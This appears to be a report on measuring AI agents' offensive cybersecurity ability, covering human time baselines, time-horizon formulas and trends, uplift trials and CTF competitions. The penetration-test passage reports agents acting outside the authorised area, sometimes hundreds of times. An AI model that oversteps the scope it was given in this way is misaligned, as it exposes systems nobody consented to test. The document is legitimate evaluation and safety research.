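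METR's dataset lists 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 hours for the hard one. An inflated report alone would not explain why the easy version has the longer time, so at least one of the two estimates must be badly wrong.

These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different tasks. Cut-offs and dropped attempts shorten METR's measured times, which are mostly for easier tasks. Pay for longer hours may lengthen the estimates, which are mostly for harder ones. As the contributor points out, together they would widen the gap between the times for easier and harder tasks, so a model that moves from the easier tasks to the harder ones would appear to have improved more than it has.

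In the contributor's reanalysis, leaving out the estimated tasks barely changed METR's trend. This may be because METR had corrected the bias well, or because models at the time failed most of the estimated tasks, so errors in the estimates had little effect. The second reason no longer applies to models that solve day-long tasks, and the contributor had warned that it might not last.

METR's replies to the post focused on other parts of the reanalysis, but one is relevant to interpreting the human times. Its author ranked the study's claims by METR's confidence in them. METR was most confident that the trend on its tasks was roughly exponential, less confident about the exact pace, even less about the figure for any single model, and least confident about how far the results apply to real software work.

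### Checking estimates against measured times

An evaluator can test an estimate of how long a task takes by having people do the task. Kwa and colleagues tried this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs that earlier annotators had sorted by how long a fix should take. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compares a finance professional's estimates with the hours analysts spent. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work by consultants, bankers and lawyers, experts who had not helped write the tasks completed 96 of them from scratch.

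| Tasks | Estimate | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Software fixes, shortest category (4 tasks) | Under 15 minutes | 33 minutes (geometric mean) |
| Software fixes, 1–4 hour category (2 tasks) | 1–4 hours | 2–3 hours |
| *FrontierFinance* | 12.5 hours on average | Over 18 hours on average |
| *APEX-Agents* (96 tasks) | 1.70 hours on average | 1.37 hours on average |

The errors go in both directions. The software annotators were too optimistic about the shortest fixes, which took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But the annotators had assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, and the contractors had not. Part of the gap therefore comes from the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code rather than from bad judgement about the work.

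The finance estimates assumed a smooth run through a familiar process, while the analysts also had to follow an unfamiliar set of marking rules. Their times ranged from 6.5 to 35 hours. The *APEX-Agents* estimates were about 24% too high. (The paper says 33%, which fits the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours, better than the estimate for these 96 tasks.)

None of these are hacking tasks, so the results can't be used to correct the times in a security benchmark. The time needed for a CTF puzzle may be harder to estimate than the time for a spreadsheet task, because missing one clue can add a whole day. An evaluator that has timed part of its suite, as AISI has, can test its estimators by asking them how long those tasks take without showing them the measured times.

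### When most of the time goes into finding the trick

Even an accurate measurement can be hard to interpret when a task depends on a known attack. Suppose one expert already knows about the published colliding inputs for MurmurHash3 and solves Diffecient in 15 minutes, while another needs 8 hours to find them. The geometric mean of their times is 1.4 hours, which is far from both. Experience can make a similar difference in real contests. When Petrov and Volkov asked fast human teams how they had kept up with AI agents, the players said they already knew the standard techniques for such puzzles.

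Language models have read far more than any one expert, so they may need little of the time that people spend looking things up. Kwa and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared contractors and models on METR's own software. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models consistently did but seemed to struggle with the wider context of a real codebase. An eight-hour task that is mostly searching for the right paper may therefore be much easier for a model than one that is mostly debugging. Screen recordings like METR's can show how people divided their time between searching and debugging, unlike a first-solve time or an estimate of the total.

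## Turning human times into a time horizon

Once each task has a human time, evaluators can turn a model's successes and failures into a single figure, its time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has about an even chance of solving a task that takes a skilled person an hour. In early 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about three hours on hacking tasks, and recent estimates put the doubling time at roughly five months.

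### The formula

Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian write the curve with base-2 logarithms, which makes it easy to work by hand:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of solving a task, t is the human time for that task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and e is about 2.718. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t has to double to reach h. When t equals h, the difference is zero and p is 1/2.

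For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, the formula gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | log₂ h − log₂ t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 27% |
| 4 hours | −2 | 12% |
| 8 hours | −3 | 5% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This success rate corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches ln 4, or about 1.39, doublings below the 50% horizon of 60 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore 60 / 2^1.39, or about 23 minutes.

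Real models can have shallower curves. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.7. Slopes are comparable only if the curves were fitted with the same logarithm base. With natural logarithms, a slope of 1 would put the 80% horizon in the example at 15 minutes instead of 23.

METR typically runs a model about eight times on each task, then picks the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are near-copies of each other, so METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, which makes a family of four count as two tasks.

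Time horizon estimates have wide error bars. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

The doubling time comes from a second fit, of a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days on METR's tasks, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. Fitting the 80% horizons instead gave 213 days. They trust this trend more than any single horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises all the models' horizons together.

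### What a horizon does not mean

A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person three hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent may also run for much longer than its horizon without making progress.

Peters (2025) argued that the main purpose of horizons is to make results understandable to policymakers, and gave the example of telling them that models can "sustain" a 6-minute offensive task half the time. A listener could easily misread this as meaning that the model can work for only six minutes.

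A 50% horizon is also an average across tasks, so a model may reliably succeed at some tasks of that length and reliably fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone attacking or defending a particular system therefore learns little from the average.

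Horizons also differ a lot between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. AISI therefore attaches conditions to its results. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's own suite.

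### Estimates for hacking

Peters applied METR's method to hacking in 2025 and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. The horizon had been doubling about every five months. On the CTF tasks, models could make at most 15 or 25 tool calls, depending on the benchmark. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so luck could affect the ranking. Peters thinks luck probably explains why o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3.

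Lyptus Research repeated Peters's analysis in 2026 with time estimates from security professionals. It kept the original five task sets and added two, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, that use vulnerabilities in real software. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models since 2019 and every 5.7 months across those since 2024.

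The 3.2-hour horizon is 32 times the 6-minute one, but the newest models in the two studies are only about eight months apart. At Lyptus's recent pace, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. The newest models were above the trend, which explains some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the new human times, the new tasks and the looser limits on the agents. Putting the two horizons on one chart would therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

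The long-run trends also disagree. Extending Peters's five-month doubling time back from mid-2025 to GPT-2's release in November 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than the shortest task in the set. Lyptus's chart starts with GPT-2 at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder. A trend that begins with such a weak model depends heavily on how the evaluator scores a few very short tasks, so the figures for recent years are more useful.

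AISI reports 80% horizons on its private tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

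| Study | Models covered | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Earlier estimate | 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

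Peters's and Lyptus's studies are not independent, because they share most of their benchmarks and Peters describes the Lyptus study as the published output of a grant that also helped fund Peters's move into AI safety research. AISI's result is a better check because it uses separate tasks. AISI also calculates that METR's software tasks give a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Some agreement is expected because the groups largely tested the same companies' models, but it would be surprising if unrelated errors in three sets of human times had all produced a doubling time of four to six months.

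### The effect of the token budget

Lyptus gave its agents two million tokens per task. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This roughly 3.4-fold increase is the same gain as ten months of progress at a doubling time of 5.7 months.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of the larger token budget. According to an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus re-ran the model's failures at ten million tokens. If it kept all the earlier successes, some of the increase would come from giving unlucky failures a second attempt without also retesting lucky successes. Lyptus takes the result as a sign that it still underestimates the rate of progress.

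AISI's own experiments also suggest that budgets matter, since each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. On the S-shaped curve, a higher success rate at every task length means a longer horizon, so an evaluator can lengthen a model's horizon just by allowing more tokens.

AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens when measuring its trend, so that results stay comparable over time. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit probably also makes the trend look slower than it is, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Peters set a much tighter limit of 25 tool calls. An agent under that limit could not have solved a challenge like Irregular's Spell Bound, which took GPT-5.2 Thinking about 420 turns.

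### How errors in the human times carry through

If all the recorded human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's fitted horizon h also doubles, but the slope and the doubling time don't change. This is because the formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, since log₂ h − log₂ t equals log₂(h/t).

An error that affects only the long tasks does change it. The table shows two imaginary models released 15 months apart, with true horizons of 30 minutes and 4 hours. The last row is approximate, because each fit uses tasks of all lengths.

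| Recorded human times | Earlier model | Later model | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 8 times | 5 months |
| All doubled | 1 hour | 8 hours | 8 times | 5 months |
| Doubled only for tasks over an hour | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 16 times | 3.75 months |

Peters's use of first-solve times could thus make the 6-minute horizon much too short. The five-month doubling time would be unaffected only if all the task times were too short by the same factor, and they probably were not, since the times for the very short command-line tasks were not based on first solves. If only the CTF times were too short, progress was faster than Peters's trend suggests.

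METR argues that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on its long-run trend, because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. That is about 13 doublings, so a twofold overestimate at the top end would add one false doubling to 13 real ones and make the doubling time about 7% too short. The argument is weaker for a recent period with only three or four doublings, where one false doubling would matter much more. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

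Random errors in the human times inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times were recorded as too long. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gauged the size of these errors by comparing repeated baselines for the same tasks, and by comparing estimates with times that people later achieved. About 80% of individual baselines were within a factor of three of the true time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

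METR can't remove the noise, so it added more, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. It also suggested that 80% horizons should be about 20% longer, because random errors make the curve look shallower than it is.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues for a much larger correction to the 80% horizons in the other direction. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Moss contends that METR's 80% figures apply to a task of typical difficulty and overstate current ability about tenfold. When METR used alternative curves, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon changed by a factor of about two. AISI's trend also uses 80% horizons, so the same dispute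 applies to their length in minutes or hours.

### When models solve the longest tasks

Errors in the estimated times used to seem harmless. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reanalyzed the 2025 trend and found that it projected models would complete month-long tasks before 2030, with or without the tasks whose times were estimated. Using only models since GPT-4o moved the projection to before 2028.

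One possible explanation is that the models failed most of the tasks whose times were estimated. Suppose a task has a recorded time of 16 hours but really takes 8. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the formula gives a 1.8% chance of success at 16 hours and a 4.7% chance at 8. Failure is very likely at either time, so when the model does fail, the wrong time has almost no effect on the fit.

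Suppose a later model solves this task and others like it about half the time. Its horizon will be close to their recorded length, so if those recorded times are all twice as long as they should be, its horizon will be about 16 hours instead of 8. The 2025 check can't rule out such errors for current models, because it used models whose horizons were mostly under an hour.

AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more, which Mythos Preview always solved, have few human baselines. The jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 depends on these tasks much more than the February doubling time does, because the horizons behind the doubling time were shorter. AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was 16 minutes. Errors in the human times can't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than earlier models, but they could greatly change the size of the improvement in hours.

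If a model solves every task, its time horizon can't be measured, because a longer horizon always fits the results better, so the best-fitting value is infinite. AISI reports that without its token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate horizons. Even with the limit, the upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very large.

METR has the same problem with its software tasks. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models used average success rates on the narrow tasks instead of horizons.

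When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, a few results can change the estimate by hours. METR's March analysis estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Excluding the public tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

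In another check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed data showed it doing better than it really did. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Real models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the S-shaped curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which stretches it towards longer tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon.

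### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could rise faster in some places than others. If METR's assumption were right, the curve would have been a straight line.

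Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve relating difficulty to human time was close to straight over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than a straight line did, by all 12 of their measures.

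In the extreme case where the curve is completely flat, a model with slightly less than a 50% chance of solving each of these tasks would have a horizon of about 2 minutes, and a slightly better one would have a horizon of 30 minutes. A small gain in ability would look like almost four doublings. Peters's 6-minute horizon and AISI's 16-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 both fall within this range. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, some of the measured growth in 2025 came from small gains in ability. But METR's suite consists mainly of software work, so the flat stretch could be somewhere else for hacking tasks, or not exist.

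METR's chart may still be a good record of how quickly ability has grown, even where its figures in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that does not depend on converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons.

Extending the trend to tasks that take people weeks is riskier. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line, since difficulty could level off again or rise much faster. Moss found that four growth patterns, including steady exponential growth and growth that speeds up, fit METR's data equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

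## Trials and competitions that set people beside AI

Benchmark scores and time horizons describe what an AI agent does by itself. Many attackers would instead be people who use AI as a helper, and the help may be worth more to some of them than to others. Evaluators therefore distinguish autonomous ability, which is how well the AI does alone, from uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI than without it:

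uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Suppose an agent solves 60% of a set of tasks alone, while a novice solves 5% unaided and an expert solves 90%. A novice who hands every task to the agent gains 55 percentage points. The expert can gain at most 10, though the agent may still save the expert a lot of time. A novice who gets only written advice from the same model may gain far less than 55 points, because the novice still has to carry out the advice.

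To measure how much AI helps people, an uplift trial gives it to some participants, chosen at random, and not to the others. The choice is random because people who decide to use AI may already be better or worse hackers than those who don't.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the research institute RAND to run an uplift trial with people less skilled than expert hackers (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

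The researchers divided participants into novices and a "technical" group, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Everyone had eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a complete attack.

| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate on the easiest chain | Up 18 points | Up 5 points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

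The effects on completion and speed were generally not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI gave novices no help. If the two skill groups were equally large, each combination of skill and AI access had about 39 people. By a rough calculation, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size can reach 22 points, so with an observed gain of 18 points, the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of 40 points. Detecting an 18-point gain reliably could take about 120 people in each group.

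On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed, with or without AI. The chatbots of 2025 clearly didn't enable most participants to carry out those attacks. But when both groups score close to zero, a trial can't detect smaller benefits, such as completing half of a chain instead of a quarter.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than it helped them throughout the attack. Model refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

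The speed figures are weaker evidence than the completion rates because they cover only people who finished. If AI helps some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times count only in the AI group. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers within them, so it doesn't remove this bias.

### The same challenges with newer agents

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND released a follow-up with a very different result. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and intervened only when processes hung.

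Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges without cyber expertise. This is plausible, but they did not recruit novices to test it or randomise anything. They compared runs by RAND's researchers in 2026 with the participants' results from the earlier trial. The follow-up therefore measures autonomous ability with light supervision, while the trial measured uplift. In at least one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target.

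Both the models and the tools had changed since the trial. The trial's participants used chatbots, while Claude Code runs commands itself and reads the output. RAND's comparison can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, RAND would have had to run the old models in Claude Code and give people the new models as chatbots.

A live contest on a university campus offers some indirect evidence. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) tested three models in four agents on 17 newly written challenges, with up to three attempts at each. The table shows how many the agents solved.

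| Agent | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench's agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| NYU's agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| A commercial security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The large gains came from combining a strong model with an agent that could install tools and type commands freely. A better agent made little difference with the weakest model, and neither did a better model when it used Cybench's agent. If the same holds for RAND's challenges, the new models and the new tools both mattered, and it would make little sense to attribute a separate share of the gains to each.

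The contest also showed why chatbots can be a poor way to use a capable model. Forty-one of the 95 players joined the study and could use the same three models through a chat assistant. Many pasted in the whole challenge and asked the assistant to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions, and they typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, which an agent does automatically. The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It took about four hours of running time and cost about $95.

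In a study by Tang and colleagues, 85% of players who reported little experience with either CTFs or AI solved one challenge or none, while 91% of those new to CTFs but experienced with AI solved several. This suggests that how much AI helps a novice depends heavily on whether they know how to use it, but the study doesn't prove it because there was no group without AI. The researchers also measured AI experience by the number of security challenges people said they had already solved with it, so some of the "AI experts" may just have been better at puzzles.

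### What AI adds to practitioners

RAND's trial left out professional hackers. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a network to find its weaknesses. They matched participants into pairs by experience, then gave one member of each pair, chosen at random, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model they chose partly because it seldom refused such work. Everyone had eight hours. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

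Participants in the test wrote up the weaknesses they had demonstrated, and experts scored each one from 1 to 8 points for severity. Unlike a CTF task, the test had no flag to show when the work was done.

| | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs with a finding on the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
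| Runs with an action outside the authorised area | 2 | 15 | 1 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with AI found, 11 of them serious.

The agent alone scored higher than the average person who used it, so much of the uplift may have come from work the agent could have done without human help. People seem to have helped most with getting from the outer network into the internal one. Thirteen of the assisted participants (65%) managed this, and the agent alone did not. But the agent's single run is weak evidence, because even with the same 65% chance of getting in, it would fail 35% of the time.

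The logs make it more plausible that people contributed something. The 20 assisted participants all started by handing the whole job to the agent, but then intervened 1,131 times, an average of about 57 times each. In nearly half of these cases, they told the agent what to do next. They were less successful at keeping it within the authorised area. The assisted group went outside that area 505 times, compared with 8 for the other group, although four people accounted for most of the 505.

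These results describe ordinary practitioners better than elite hackers, since half of the people without AI reported two findings or fewer. As an example of what a specialist can add, Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent, after the campus contest, to retry the five challenges it had failed with a person steering it. The agent solved two more, which would have moved it from second place to first.

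On one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. A person experienced in reverse engineering told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. Some of the improvement could also have come from the extra attempts themselves, because the developers did not give the agent the same extra attempts without help.

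### Competitions open to AI teams

Contests have many more human participants than researchers can afford to recruit for a trial. But the organisers don't assign AI to participants at random, and they use "AI team" to mean anything from an unattended program to a group of professionals with an agent.

| Contest | AI entrants | Did people steer the AI? | How the teams came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
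| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | 7 agents | Little or not at all | AI developers accepted an invitation or volunteered; human teams signed up |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | 4 agents | Not reported | Two AI teams from the previous contest; human teams signed up |
| NeuroGrid, November 2025 | 120 teams | Yes | Teams registered as AI-agent or human-only teams |
| Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 2026 | 54 teams with agent accounts | Agents belonged to human teams | Teams decided whether to bring an agent |

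Petrov and Volkov ran the AI tracks at the first two contests for Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. At AI vs. Humans, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The best agent finished 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge.

The organisers had made the contest easy for AI to enter. They included only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks that an agent could solve on its own machine, and aimed for a difficulty at which their earlier agent would solve about half. At Cyber Apocalypse, where about two thirds of the challenges required interacting with another machine, the top agent from the first contest solved 20 of 62 and finished 859th. Palisade's agents, which were not built for this, solved between two and five.

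Petrov and Volkov describe the agents at AI vs. Humans as fully autonomous, but in *CAI* (2025) the developers of the top agent call it mostly autonomous, with minimal human supervision. They had spent about 500 hours building it, while another entrant solved as many challenges after 17 hours of work. The field may not have included the best agents available, because none of the nine start-ups that Palisade invited took part.

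Anthropic entered Claude in seven competitions in 2025. At AI vs. Humans, Claude started 32 minutes late and solved 19 challenges while the researcher who had started it was moving house. In a contest run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, reaching fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. It solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. These results show that in early 2025, AI working alone could solve easy tasks quickly but got stuck on hard ones.

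### Hack The Box's comparison

NeuroGrid set AI-assisted teams against human-only teams on the same 36 challenges over three days. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.7, and the AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast. But the best human-only team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

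The 3.2 ratio depends heavily on which teams are counted. Of the teams that attempted a challenge, 87 of the 120 with AI solved at least one, compared with 441 of the 958 without. Among the teams that solved at least one, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and those without solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing raises the ratio to about 2.7. The rest of the gap to 3.2 probably comes from the averaging method, which computes a ratio for each challenge and gives them all equal weight. A challenge that very few human teams solved can have a very high ratio.

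Many of the human teams that solved nothing may have tried one puzzle and left. A team that takes the trouble to set up an AI agent is probably more committed, and might have done better without it. The comparison can't separate the effect of commitment from the effect of AI.

The human team's win is also less informative than it looks, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If AI made no difference, a human-only team would finish first about 89% of the time. At least one human team solved each of the three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved, which is somewhat better evidence that the AI had limits.

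Hack The Box treats the results for all teams as a guide to people early in their careers, and those for the top 5% as a guide to elite staff. But it grouped teams by their rank in the contest, which AI had already affected, rather than by experience, so the data can't show whether AI helps novices or experts more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams, yet the advantage in solve rate was largest when the weaker teams were included. Hack The Box also warns that AI may help beginners solve tasks without learning the skills, but a three-day contest can't test this.

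By the following year, strong teams had adopted agents. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had an agent account, compared with 33 of the top 100. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from two in 2024, and the median solve came after 13.8 hours, down from 26. The challenges, players and tools had all changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to AI.

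### Why new models overtake a trial

Researchers have to choose a trial's models before the first participant starts, and then they need months to recruit people, run the sessions, analyse the data and get the report through review. The strongest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025. The last participants finished in January 2026, and at the end of May RAND reported that people with AI mostly couldn't solve the challenges. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which could solve all of them, more than three months earlier, in February. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models would have grown about fourfold between August and May.

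Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who ran uplift studies in cybersecurity, biology and other fields. The interviewees described models that change during a study, participants who keep getting better at using AI, and a shifting baseline. One remedy is to freeze the model version for the whole trial. All participants with AI then get the same treatment, but the model will be old by the time the results appear.

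The human baseline is changing because people who work without AI are becoming hard to find. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used language models for that work in the past year. A control group without AI still shows how much AI adds in total. But someone deciding whether to release a new model may care more about how much it adds beyond the models attackers already have, and measuring that would require giving the control group those models.

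Old uplift results are also hard to extrapolate. As long as a model can do only some of the steps in an attack, a novice who can't do the rest still fails, so measured uplift can stay near zero through several generations of models. Once an agent can complete every step, the novice can succeed by handing it the whole task. On RAND's harder chains, this change took less than a year.

Evaluators can quickly check whether a trial is out of date by giving its tasks to the latest agent, as RAND did for less than $20. If the agent solves them alone, a finding that novices can't solve them with AI probably no longer holds. The check doesn't work for findings about experts, because evaluators can't tell from an agent's results alone how much it would help someone who could already do the tasks.

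## Whether finding flags predicts attacks on networks and real software

Unlike a CTF player, someone attacking a company has to choose among many systems, work through several of them in turn and avoid detection, without knowing whether any has a usable flaw. Evaluators have built tests that include these difficulties, usually one or two at a time. Agents did poorly on many of these tests at first, but in late 2026 two OpenAI models broke into a realistic simulated company network, with no security team watching, in every run they completed.

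### Choosing among several targets

In Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents running three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked ten websites. Each website had a weakness modelled on a real one at a company such as an airline or a bank. Given one website at a time, all three models found the same nine flags. Including failed runs, six of the flags cost less than $1 each to find, and the other three cost between $1 and $10 each.

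The researchers then pointed the agents at the domain that hosted all the sites and asked them to find vulnerabilities anywhere on it. Agents often found several of the nine flags in a run, but never all of them, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as before. They jumped from site to site and neglected promising leads, while a human tester concentrated on whatever looked interesting. Having to choose where to look made the agents less efficient, but each flag still cost no more than $10, so the extra cost would hardly deter an attacker.

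An agent had more trouble with a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers. Investigators gave it three web directories from a preliminary scan and asked it to find out how the intruder had got in. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator ran a wider scan and within about five minutes found an exposed administration page that still had its default password. The agent had stayed within the search area it was given, so the failure was partly due to its instructions. Wiz Research and Irregular note that later models are more capable.

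*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 web challenges from earlier contests and benchmarks on one machine and left AI agents to discover them. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 11 correct flags, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with eight. Claude Opus 4.5 found seven (17.5%), although it had scored 89% on Cybench in Anthropic's tests.

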